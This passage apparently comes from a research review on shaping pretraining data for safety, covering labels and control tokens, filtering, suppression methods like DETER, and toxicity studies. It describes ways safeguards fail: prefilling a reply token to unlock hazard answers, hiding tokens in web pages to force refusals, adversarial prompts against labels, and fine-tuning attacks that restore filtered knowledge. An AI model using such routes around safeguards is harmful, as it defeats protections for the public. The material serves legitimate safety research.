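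The method also didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Raising the amount of synthetic text from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the 120-billion-parameter model worse. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, generally did as well or better. It uses a plain instruction to misbehave during fine-tuning and drops it afterwards. The exception was a set of reinforcement-learning runs that rewarded only risky advice. The model midtrained on the full mix of documents behaved well in all of these runs, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

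O'Brien, Young and colleagues apply loss masking to the marker because a model that learned to write the marker could put itself into the mode where it has learned to misbehave. In a direct comparison, the model trained without this loss masking misbehaved much more, even under a plain prompt. The researchers say they don't understand why the effect is so important.

Gao and colleagues also exclude their labels from the loss, because training a model to predict web domains slightly hurt its performance. Safe Beam Search can't do this because it relies on the model's prediction of the tag. A developer who wants a warning signal from the model has to train it to produce the label. A developer who only wants to use the label to control the model's behaviour is probably better off keeping it out of the loss.

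### Who controls the switch

The main objection to all these methods is that the unwanted material stays in the weights, and Token Inoculation shows how completely it does. When Lee and colleagues put the token at the start of the model's reply, Qwen2.5-14B refused none of the hazard questions and answered 80.4% correctly, compared with 79.2% for the original model. The quarantine marker had a similar effect, returning misbehaviour to about the level of the model without midtraining.

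Lee and colleagues reply that the provider controls the token. They assume the company keeps its weights private and sends users only the model's output. The company's software writes the start of each reply, so users can type the token only into their questions. When the researchers put the token in the question, refusals of hazard questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. If the software doesn't recognise the token and splits it into ordinary characters, refusals rise to 97.3%.

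However, typing the token into a prompt made Llama 3.1-8B refuse 99.2% of questions on non-technical subjects. Somebody could presumably hide the token in a web page to stop the model from helping anyone who asked about that page. Lee and colleagues recommend that providers strip the token from user input.

Retaining the knowledge can also be useful, because a company could use one model for everyone and supply the token only for vetted users, such as virologists. Lee and colleagues tested whether this would still work after they also trained the model to refuse jailbreak prompts. Without the token, the model then answered 1.3% of open-ended hazard questions correctly. With the token, it answered 43.6%, about as many as the original model. A model with refusal training alone answered 0.5% under the same conditions. *Deep Ignorance* had suggested serving such researchers by connecting a filtered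 model to a restricted database, which is safer if the weights leak but gives the model only what the database contains.

None of this helps once the weights are public, because anyone can then write the start of the reply. Lee and colleagues say that such an adversary is outside the scope of their method. Someone who downloads a model and gets it to produce insults gains very little, but a model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous could help someone cause serious harm. Labelling therefore suits toxic language in almost any model, but suits hazardous knowledge only in models whose owner can keep control of them.

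#### Text that argues with the label

An attacker without access to the weights can still write a long prompt that works against the label, as InstructGPT did in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. A control token is one token among what may be thousands, and the model processes them all in the same way.

Castillo and colleagues therefore move the labels out of the text. A separate network, an encoder, reads only the labels. The part of the model that writes text can use the encoder's output, but nothing in the text can change that output. They also replace the two labels with 844, which are built from the features of a sparse autoencoder and each have a short description. A developer who trained a model with only GOOD and BAD labels for toxicity would have to retrain it to steer it by political slant, for example. With 844 labels, some combination is more likely to suit the new purpose without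 retraining.

They made a second change to stop the model from ignoring the labels. Training rewards a model for using a label only so far as the label tells it something that the earlier text doesn't. If $C$ is the earlier text, $Y$ the passage to come and $F$ its labels, the best possible reduction in average loss is the mutual information

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$. In a thread of insults, the next sentence is probably another insult, and a BAD label adds little. Castillo and colleagues therefore splice passages from different documents together, so that the text before a passage is often a poor guide to it and the labels are a good one. A model trained on such data sees many more cases where the label and the earlier text point in different directions, and learns to go by the label.

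Their three-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that overcame the usual steering methods on similar open models. To rule out differences in training data, they compared a 400-million-parameter version with an ordinary model of the same size trained by the same recipe, and again their model was easier to steer and harder to attack. The attackers in these tests controlled what the model read, including prompts made of optimised numbers instead of words, but they could not write to the label channel, which an attacker with the weights could do.

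### When any pattern will do

A label doesn't have to be meaningful, as long as pages from the same source share it. Gao and colleagues replaced each web domain with a random string and got the same average score as with the real domains, 56.7%.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found a similar effect in fine-tuning. Training with a fixed, arbitrary prompt could keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt was absent, even though the prompt was unrelated to the trait. In this effect, which they call conditionalization, the model learns to show the trait only in a context that looks like training. Formatting tokens and repeated phrases can have the same effect as prompts. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of inoculation prompting's success comes from conditionalization, and the share seems to depend strongly on the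 setup.

A label's meaning does seem to add to its effect. O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried midtraining documents in which the quarantine marker made an AI system talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. These reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points and other misbehaviour by 13, while documents about unsafe behaviour reduced them by about 32 and 20. Using the marker's name as ordinary text, with no midtraining, produced no reduction. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that prompts asking for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts in models with 6.9 billion parameters.

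Because a model can learn to respond to arbitrary patterns, a developer can use a new token with no prior associations as a label. But the model may attach the unwanted behaviour to something other than the label. If most of the sentences marked BAD came from one forum with an unusual layout, the layout could become another trigger that the developer doesn't know about. Riché and Warncke's remedy for prompts is to rephrase them constantly so that no fixed wording recurs, but this also made the unwanted trait show up more.

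Good behaviour can also come to depend on a label. In Riché and Warncke's experiments, fixed prompts sometimes suppressed the trait the researchers wanted to keep. Token Inoculation shows a similar loss. Qwen2.5-14B answered 53.6% of the virology questions correctly with the token, the same as the original model, but 45.2% without it. Ordinary users, who would not have the token, could no longer get all of the virology knowledge that the model still had.

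## How much the model still knows of the filtered content

Control tokens leave the filtered knowledge in the model's weights, whereas developers who delete, replace or loss-mask text hope to leave less of it there. Checking whether they succeed is hard, because a model that answers badly may lack the knowledge or may have it and fail to show it. Researchers test for latent knowledge in four ways, and the results don't always agree.

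The easiest of the four tests is to measure the model's loss on text from the forget domain. It needs no questions or grading and works even for small models. But the loss partly reflects how well the model predicts the style of medical papers, which isn't medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that it is a biased test of loss masking, because masking removes exactly the training that lowers this loss. Exam questions test particular facts, but scores stop falling at chance, so they can't separate two models that are both guessing. Free-response questions require the model to produce the fact itself. The fourth test measures how much fine-tuning restores the ability. It comes closest to measuring latent knowledge, because a little training quickly brings back knowledge that the model still has but no longer shows.

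Results for the unlearning method RMU show why the fourth test matters. RMU fine-tunes a trained model so that its activations on unwanted text move towards a random direction, while its activations on other text stay the same. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, a model treated with RMU had a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of a model trained with placeholder substitution, so by loss alone it appeared to have much less medical knowledge. But its loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the other model's fell gradually.

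### Turning loss into compute

It is hard to say whether a loss of 2.9 on medical text is a lot of ignorance or a little. Rathi and Radford therefore convert losses into training compute. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot each one's medical loss against the compute it used. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

$$L_b = k\,C_b^{-\alpha}.$$

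Here $L_b$ is the unfiltered model's loss, $C_b$ is its compute, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants that describe the line. Suppose a filtered model used compute $C_f$ and reached the loss $L_f$. An unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with

$$C_b^{*} = \left(\frac{k}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{compute slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b^{*}}.$$

The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

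| Training compute (invented units) | Medical loss, unfiltered | Medical loss, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.20 | – |
| 100 | 2.56 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.90 |

The larger filtered model has a loss of 2.90, between the unfiltered losses at 10 and 100 units. On a logarithmic scale, it lies 44% of the way from 3.20 to 2.56, since $\ln(3.20/2.90)/\ln(3.20/2.56) = 0.44$. An unfiltered model would therefore need about $10^{1.44} \approx 28$ units to match it. The filtered model used 1,000, so the compute slowdown is about 36.

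### Medicine after three kinds of filtering

For Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was over 7,000-fold when offending spans were replaced with placeholders and about 30-fold when whole documents were deleted. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The slowdown of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and the researchers gave each model data in proportion to its size. Their largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest, so it used about 900 times as much compute. A 7,000th of the largest model's compute is less than the smallest model used, so unless the baseline included still smaller models, the researchers must have extended the line past their data. The slowdown of 30 is well within the range of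 compute they tested.

The difference between the methods is much smaller on exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The models with token-level filtering did somewhat worse than the one with document deletion on the US exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. The researchers saw the same pattern when they hid the options from the models and compared the loss on each possible answer.

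The free-response test used health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and a language model graded the answers. According to the paper's main text, token-level filtering made answers about 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's and 10 times less correct. A chart caption in the same paper gives these factors as 3 and up to 20, respectively. Document deletion had a weaker effect by both sets of figures.

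The sample answers show more clearly what is missing. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described a sore throat, a runny nose and a low fever. All three filtered models answered as if "cold" referred to temperature. The document-deletion model put a cold below 40°F and Covid below 70°F, but also listed coughing and congestion. The loss-masking model also gave temperatures, and added that Covid is a virus. The placeholder-substitution model wrote only about a "lack of heat". These are single answers from small models, but they fit the idea that deletion leaves some medical text in the remaining documents and loss masking leaves medical words readable.

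The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with document deletion needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with placeholder substitution needed 13 times as many.

Placeholder substitution did better than document deletion, or about the same, on all these tests, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the measure. Its compute slowdown was over 230 times that of document deletion, while an attacker needed only about 9 times as many tokens to undo it. A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean an attacker faces 7,000 times the work, because the attacker starts from a model that already has good English and a fair amount of biology, and only has to add the medicine.

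### A second comparison with a smaller gap

Glarou and Jaggi later repeated the comparison with the same web corpus and nearly the same definition of medicine, and found a much smaller advantage. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, relative to a model of the same size trained with document deletion. The last column shows their own method, DETER.

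| Parameters | Document deletion | Placeholder substitution | Deletion, then RMU | Deletion with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 1 | 1.51 | 1.43 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 1 | 2.16 | 1.47 | 20.36 |

RMU can't be used to compare the two studies, because Rathi and Radford test it as an alternative to filtering, whereas Glarou and Jaggi apply it to a model trained on data from which medical documents had already been deleted. It is better to compare placeholder substitution with document deletion, which gives a ratio of about 9 in Rathi and Radford's study and at most 2.16 in Glarou and Jaggi's.

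Some of the difference may come from the document filters. Glarou and Jaggi deleted the most medical-looking documents until they had removed 20% of the corpus's tokens, which caught 99% of the medical documents in their test set. Rathi and Radford used the threshold with the best F1 score, which flagged 18% of documents. The two cuts are similar in size, but Glarou and Jaggi explicitly aimed to miss almost no medical documents, and a more thorough deletion leaves less for a token filter to improve on.

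The token filters also differ, though this doesn't obviously explain the gap. Glarou and Jaggi hid 15% of tokens from the three smaller models and 20% from the largest, well above the 9.2% that the threshold with the best F1 score would have flagged. They chose the 15% rate so that the smallest model's loss on general text would match DETER's rather than document deletion's. Placeholder substitution made a modest gain but left general loss slightly higher than deletion did.

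Model size probably explains another part. The largest model in the second study is a little over half the size of the largest in the first, and the advantage was growing with model size. But the last rise, from 1.50 to 2.16, coincides with the change from 15% to 20%, so it can't be attributed entirely to size.

The attacks also used different optimizers (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes). Glarou and Jaggi trained and attacked their models with Muon, while Rathi and Radford used the older AdamW. For the smallest model, undoing document deletion took 0.27 million tokens with AdamW and 0.13 million with Muon. A faster attack makes differences between filters harder to detect. Each update used about 41,000 tokens, so the billion-parameter model with document deletion recovered in two or three updates and the one with placeholder substitution in five or six. Ratios between such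 small numbers are imprecise, even averaged over three runs of the attack, and each model was pretrained only once.

The studies all found the same method harder to undo, but they don't establish how much harder, and the factor of 9 isn't reliable enough for a developer to plan around.

#### Matching the papers without relearning the medicine

Glarou and Jaggi also tested their 521-million-parameter models on medical questions at the point when the attack had brought their loss on PubMed papers down to the unfiltered model's. Before the attack, the document-deletion model's loss on correct answers was 1.37 per token higher than the unfiltered model's. After it, the difference was 1.54, which means that the model gave each token of a correct answer, on average, about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it.

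So the attack had restored the model's ability to predict medical papers but had not improved its ability to answer medical questions. This supports the suspicion that the small token counts in this study partly measure how quickly a model learns the style of journal articles. An attacker who wants usable answers would need more training than the table suggests, or different data.

### Training against the deleted documents

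After a normal deletion, the removed documents play no further part. Glarou and Jaggi use the most clearly medical ones, which hold 5% of the corpus's tokens, as examples of what the model should predict badly. Ordinary pretraining continues on the filtered corpus. After every 50 steps, the model takes one step that lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

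on $n$ tokens of deleted text. This is ordinary training with the sign reversed, usually called gradient ascent. The learning rate for these steps is five times the normal one, or three times for the largest model, and the extra steps add about 2% to the cost of training.

Unlikelihood loss, which Wang and colleagues used on toxic sentences, lowers a token's score less strongly as the token becomes less probable. Gradient ascent lowers it more strongly, because the size of the gradient on the score of a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$. Continuing to lower the scores of improbable tokens seems to matter, because a version of gradient ascent that stopped once a token was less likely than a random guess gave a worse trade-off between resistance and general ability.

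At 1.03 billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo DETER and 0.10 million to undo deletion alone, the 20-fold gain shown in the table. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the number used in pretraining. When the researchers extended the attack to 16 million tokens, DETER kept some advantage over deletion on medical questions, but the model with placeholder substitution had caught up with DETER. They have not yet tried combining the two.

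It is also unclear whether DETER leaves the model with less knowledge or with the same knowledge in a form that is harder to rebuild. A high loss can be misleading here, as one side experiment shows. An optimizer keeps a running record of recent updates, and DETER keeps separate records for normal and reversed training. When the researchers used a single record in a small model, medical loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, yet the model was no harder to restore. Most of the added loss disappeared in the first few steps of restoring it.

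Starting late makes filtering much less effective but can make suppression slightly more effective. Rathi and Radford found that loss masking was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, since the model had by then learned a good deal of medicine. When DETER, a suppression method, began 60% of the way through training a 521-million-parameter model, restoring the filtered knowledge took 16 times as many tokens as it did after deletion alone, compared with 13.5 times when DETER ran from the start. The late start did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology, however.

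### How knowledge gets past a filter

Some of the filtered content still reaches the model because the filter misses it. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random, which let some medical tokens through and filtered out some harmless ones. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in twenty would raise this to about 15%. The slowdown dropped sharply with the first additional errors and then levelled off, so the last few points of accuracy matter a lot. Real errors may do more or less damage than random ones. For example, a classifier that consistently overlooks one branch of medicine could leave that branch intact.

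With loss masking, the model still sees the medical words as context and can learn from them, even if the classifier is perfect. Wang and colleagues want this for toxic text, but it also lets the model learn hazardous knowledge that the filter is meant to keep out. This probably explains why loss masking withstood 3 times as many tokens as RMU, while placeholder substitution withstood 13 times as many.

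#### Facts spread over several sentences

A model can also learn a fact after a span filter has removed every sentence that states it. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this with 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They took a 572-million-parameter model that had learned English, trained it further on Persian web text with different sentences removed, and asked it about the facts in Persian. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were chosen to be plausible.

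| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Those naming both halves of a fact (Einstein and Princeton) | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All those naming the subject (Einstein) | 8.5% | 32.4% |

The original English model, which had never read Persian, scored 26.0%, so that is the sensible baseline. Filtering out the sentences that state the facts outright removed only about a third of the model's gain over that baseline. Oji and colleagues suspect that it learned the rest from neighbouring sentences. For example, one sentence may introduce Einstein and the next may say that "he" died in Princeton. A filter that checks each sentence separately would keep both. This is good evidence for the main argument for deleting whole documents, which is that a model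 can often learn the same thing from the text around an offending span.

Removing every mention of the subject worked better but still left the model above 26%. Some of the remaining knowledge came from English. The model answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian when it could answer them in English, and 24.4% when it couldn't. Very little transferred for people whom the English text rarely mentioned. The transfer was weak overall, but it means a developer who filters only the English part of a multilingual corpus can't assume the other parts are harmless.

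Deleting whole documents has a similar problem. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that removing the documents relevant to a fact consistently made models less likely to learn it, but did not always prevent it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that text about other facts may contain enough information to answer a question or make an educated guess.

#### A test that placeholders can pass too easily

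In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations with numbered placeholders throughout the pretraining text. A placeholder such as PERSON184 always stood for the same name within a document. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions asked without supporting text fell from 34.7% to 3.9%, even though the filter missed 10–13% of the names.

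The researchers put the same placeholders into the test questions, so a model asked where PERSON1 was born can't answer, whatever it has learned about Barack Obama from mentions the filter missed. The result shows that the whole system, with placeholders in both training and use, recalls almost nothing. It gives little evidence of what someone could extract from the weights by typing the real name. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that descriptions can identify people without naming them, as in a sentence about the country's 44th president and the island state where he was born.

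#### Piecing a fact together from hints

The most worrying possibility is that the model works out a fact that no document contains. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between known cities and five places with code names. "City 50337", for example, was 16,900 km from Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the place with the code name, and the distances contained some random error, so no single statement was enough to identify the place.

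The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any of the distances. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over the five places. When it also had to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%. The model did this without writing out any reasoning. It essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt instead, so it had probably worked out the cities during training.

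When a developer filters out hazardous biology, the deleted fact is like the hidden city, and the ordinary laboratory protocols left in the corpus are like the distances. The comparison is loose, because GPT-3.5 was trained on about 5,000 statements about each city, all similar in form and bearing on one unknown, and it could already locate Paris. Hints about a dangerous procedure would be rarer and more varied, and the model would have to use them to infer something that had never appeared in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this in cases that matter for safety.

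Later work has extended the finding, but also by fine-tuning finished models on data built for the purpose. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make risky choices and could then report that they were risk-seeking. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to make sense of later examples. The closest evidence from actual filtering suggests the opposite. When Maiwald and colleagues deleted some groups of viruses from a protein model's data, the model did not readily reconstruct them from the others.

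### Whether larger models recover more

Compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and both improve with size. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't by itself show that filtering works better on bigger models. In the invented table, the smaller filtered model has a loss of 3.10, which an unfiltered model would reach with about 14 units of compute, for a slowdown of 7. The larger filtered model has a slowdown of 36, but its loss is lower and matches that of an unfiltered model trained with 28 units, so it has more medical knowledge than the smaller one.

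Rathi and Radford's filtered models behave this way. Their medical loss falls as compute grows, but more slowly than that of the unfiltered models. If the filtered models' loss falls as $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, the equivalent unfiltered compute rises as $C^{\beta/\alpha}$. In the invented example, ten times the compute doubles the equivalent unfiltered compute. For somebody worried about misuse, this equivalent compute matters more than the slowdown, because a model becomes dangerous when it can give real help, regardless of how much better an unfiltered model would be.

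Rathi and Radford also suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful that a user supplies in the prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. There are some grounds for the worry. Treutlein and colleagues found GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts on all four tasks where they compared them, though the two models may differ in more than size. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns can change abruptly with its size and with the share of the relevant text in its training data. Text too rare to teach a small model anything might therefore be enough to teach a large one, and a smooth trend among small models would not predict the change.

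However, filtered protein models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no sign of catching up, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found that larger filtered models learned the excluded subject less well. Those models are still far smaller than commercial ones.

Even if large models could fill the gaps, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length before answering, which would give a program that monitors its written reasoning much more to examine. This argument applies to knowledge a model works out while answering, but GPT-3.5 had identified City 50337 before anybody asked, without writing anything a monitor could have read.

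## Recognising, refusing and producing such content

A filter that keeps a model from learning about a subject also affects how the model responds when the subject comes up. Some developers expect cleaner training text to give cleaner output, because models reproduce what they are trained on. Others think a model has to be trained on toxic text to recognise it, and that without this training it will be worse at moderating a forum and harder to steer away from producing insults.

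Both views can be right, because the same filter may make a model produce less toxic text and also make it worse at recognising such text. The evidence also covers different kinds of material. Most of it is about toxic language, though an experiment by Maini and colleagues is about many kinds of harmful requests. Only the tests by Rathi and Radford are about a body of knowledge, and their results are nearly the opposite of the rest.

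### Cleaner text and cleaner output

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at Cohere ran an early test of the first view in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They wrote short "trigger phrases" that summed up racist or jingoistic rhetoric and added each one after the opening of every document in a web corpus. An unfiltered model with 1.5 billion parameters then calculated how probable the phrase was as a continuation. The filter deleted documents for which a phrase was likely, because they probably expressed similar views. Filtering made the corpus 3.7% smaller.

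They then trained models with 355 million parameters and scored 5,000 texts from each with Perspective API. Models trained on the filtered corpus had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with a list of banned words.

Eleven of the team's colleagues also read a sample of the documents. Of those the filter had marked for deletion, 9.4% were harmful and 83% were harmless. Another 5.9% discussed hateful material without endorsing it or argued against it, about seven times the share among the documents the filter kept (0.8%). Deleting these documents hurts a model's ability to recognise hateful content, because a page that explains what is wrong with a racist claim is good material for learning to do so.

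Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried much stricter filters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages, after deleting every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and checked whether any was toxic. The last two rows of the table add an output filter. The model writes up to four candidate texts, and a separate classifier picks the first that seems clean enough, or the least toxic if none does.

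| Share of documents kept | Output filter | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 85% | No | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 57% | No | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 22% | No | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| 100% | Yes | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| 22% | Yes | 1% | 1% | 8% |

Deleting more text generally gave cleaner output, which supports the first view. But adding an output filter to a model trained on unfiltered data worked better than deleting 78% of the training documents. The two methods also worked well together, so data filtering is still useful alongside an output filter.

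Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after strong filtering, they judged most of the texts that Perspective API scored as very likely toxic to be false alarms. Of the strictest model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The table therefore probably understates how much the strictest filters helped, and it is a poor guide when toxicity is low.

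Welbl and colleagues found that filtering only modestly reduced a model's ability to recognise toxic text. A simple classifier that used the model's activations to detect such text had an F1 score of 0.78 with the standard model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. The strictest filter made the model much worse at predicting toxic text, raising its loss by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic, compared with 7% on those least likely to be.

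### The same filter weakens recognition

The best-known evidence for the second view comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. For the toxicity experiments, they deleted documents whose Perspective API score was above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the lowest-scoring documents and so makes the corpus more toxic on average.

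They tested recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then scoring it on four test sets. Any weakness found here therefore remained after direct training on the task. They tested output by measuring how often the models continued several kinds of prompt with toxic text. The table shows the average change on each group of tests, relative to a model trained on all of C4.

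| Filter on C4 | Documents kept | Toxic output | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, deletes scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| List of banned words | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

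Stricter filters reduce a model's toxic output much more than its ability to recognise toxicity. The strictest filter halves toxic output and lowers the recognition score by about a twentieth. Most of that drop comes from two sets of adversarial examples, which are designed to be hard to classify. On the harder of the two, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A filtered model may still recognise crude abuse and mainly miss subtle abuse.

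The thresholds don't match those in the DeepMind experiment. Longpre and colleagues deleted 39% of documents with a threshold of 0.3, while DeepMind deleted only 15% with a threshold of 0.2. This may be partly because DeepMind used the published C4, which leaves out pages containing words on a banned list, whereas Longpre and colleagues kept those pages.

Stricter filters also leave less text to train on, but this is probably not the main reason they weaken recognition. Recognition improved when the inverse filter deleted 8% of the documents, and it improved by 1.8% when a separate filter for low-quality writing deleted more than half of C4.

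The small differences are less reliable. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, and they report two conflicting sets of scores for unfiltered C4. On one recognition test, the scores are 91.2 and 93.1, a larger gap than most of the filters produced. The inverse filter scored 93.2 on that test, so its apparent gain may be noise. The overall trend is more convincing because recognition falls steadily across the thresholds, including on the Pile. On that dataset, the strictest filter cut toxic output by 31.1% and recognition by 2.7%.

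Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter for developers who want a model to detect toxic text. More broadly, they suggest prioritising recognition during pretraining, because methods applied later can curb toxic output. That advice depends on those methods working well on a model trained on a lot of toxic text, which their experiments did not test.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and argued that toxic pretraining text can make the finished model less toxic. They assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A developer can then steer a model away from toxicity by pushing its activations backwards along the toxicity direction as it generates text. If a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, some directions must overlap, so pushing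 the activations along one also moves them along others.

They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept $i$ by its closest neighbour:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the religion direction. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes them 8 units away from religion, and the model may start to avoid or mishandle the topic. With an overlap of 0.3, they would move 3 units away from religion.

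Li and colleagues first tested this on a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. In that setup, the average entanglement can't go below 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but became less entangled as they added examples of it. They suspected that toxicity is similarly entangled in a model trained on clean text.

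#### From clean web pages to 4chan

They then trained versions of OLMo 1B on a mix of C4, which they treated as clean, and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised 4chan's share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step. The corpus ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

The researchers looked for a better internal representation of toxicity by fitting a separate linear probe to each attention head, a small unit that carries information between positions. The probes classified 8,960 ToxiGen statements. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none. This gain is small, but the model with 4chan text also had more heads with highly accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best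 heads.

The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic entries for the model trained only on C4 and 11 for the model also trained on 4chan. The first list includes "Gay" and "rapper", which suggests that the direction partly represented the people toxic language is often aimed at, rather than toxicity itself. The second includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jews", so adding 4chan data did not eliminate this problem.

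Without any correction, the models became more toxic as 4chan's share of the corpus rose, at least up to 20%. This share is not the same as the share of toxic sentences. With steering, toxicity fell as 4chan's share rose to 10% and then climbed again, though it stayed below the level of the steered clean model. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column is the loss on ordinary web text. INST is an earlier method that labels each training text as toxic or non-toxic with a sentence placed before it.

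| Model and correction | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
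| 10% 4chan, instruction in the prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At any given steering strength, the model trained on 4chan data is less toxic than the clean model. But medium and strong steering also raise its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering has about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the benefit of the 4chan data depends heavily on the test. The 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

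The losses also fit the explanation rather badly. If training on 4chan had disentangled toxicity from other concepts, the same push should have done less harm to everything else, but it did more. The push may have been larger in practice because the toxicity signal was stronger. Either way, the result is better supported than the explanation.

Preference training gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After DPO, a model pretrained on no 4chan text scored 38.86 for toxicity on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts. A model pretrained on 10% 4chan text scored 27.45 and 13.02, with almost the same loss. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the benefit was less than three points on either test.

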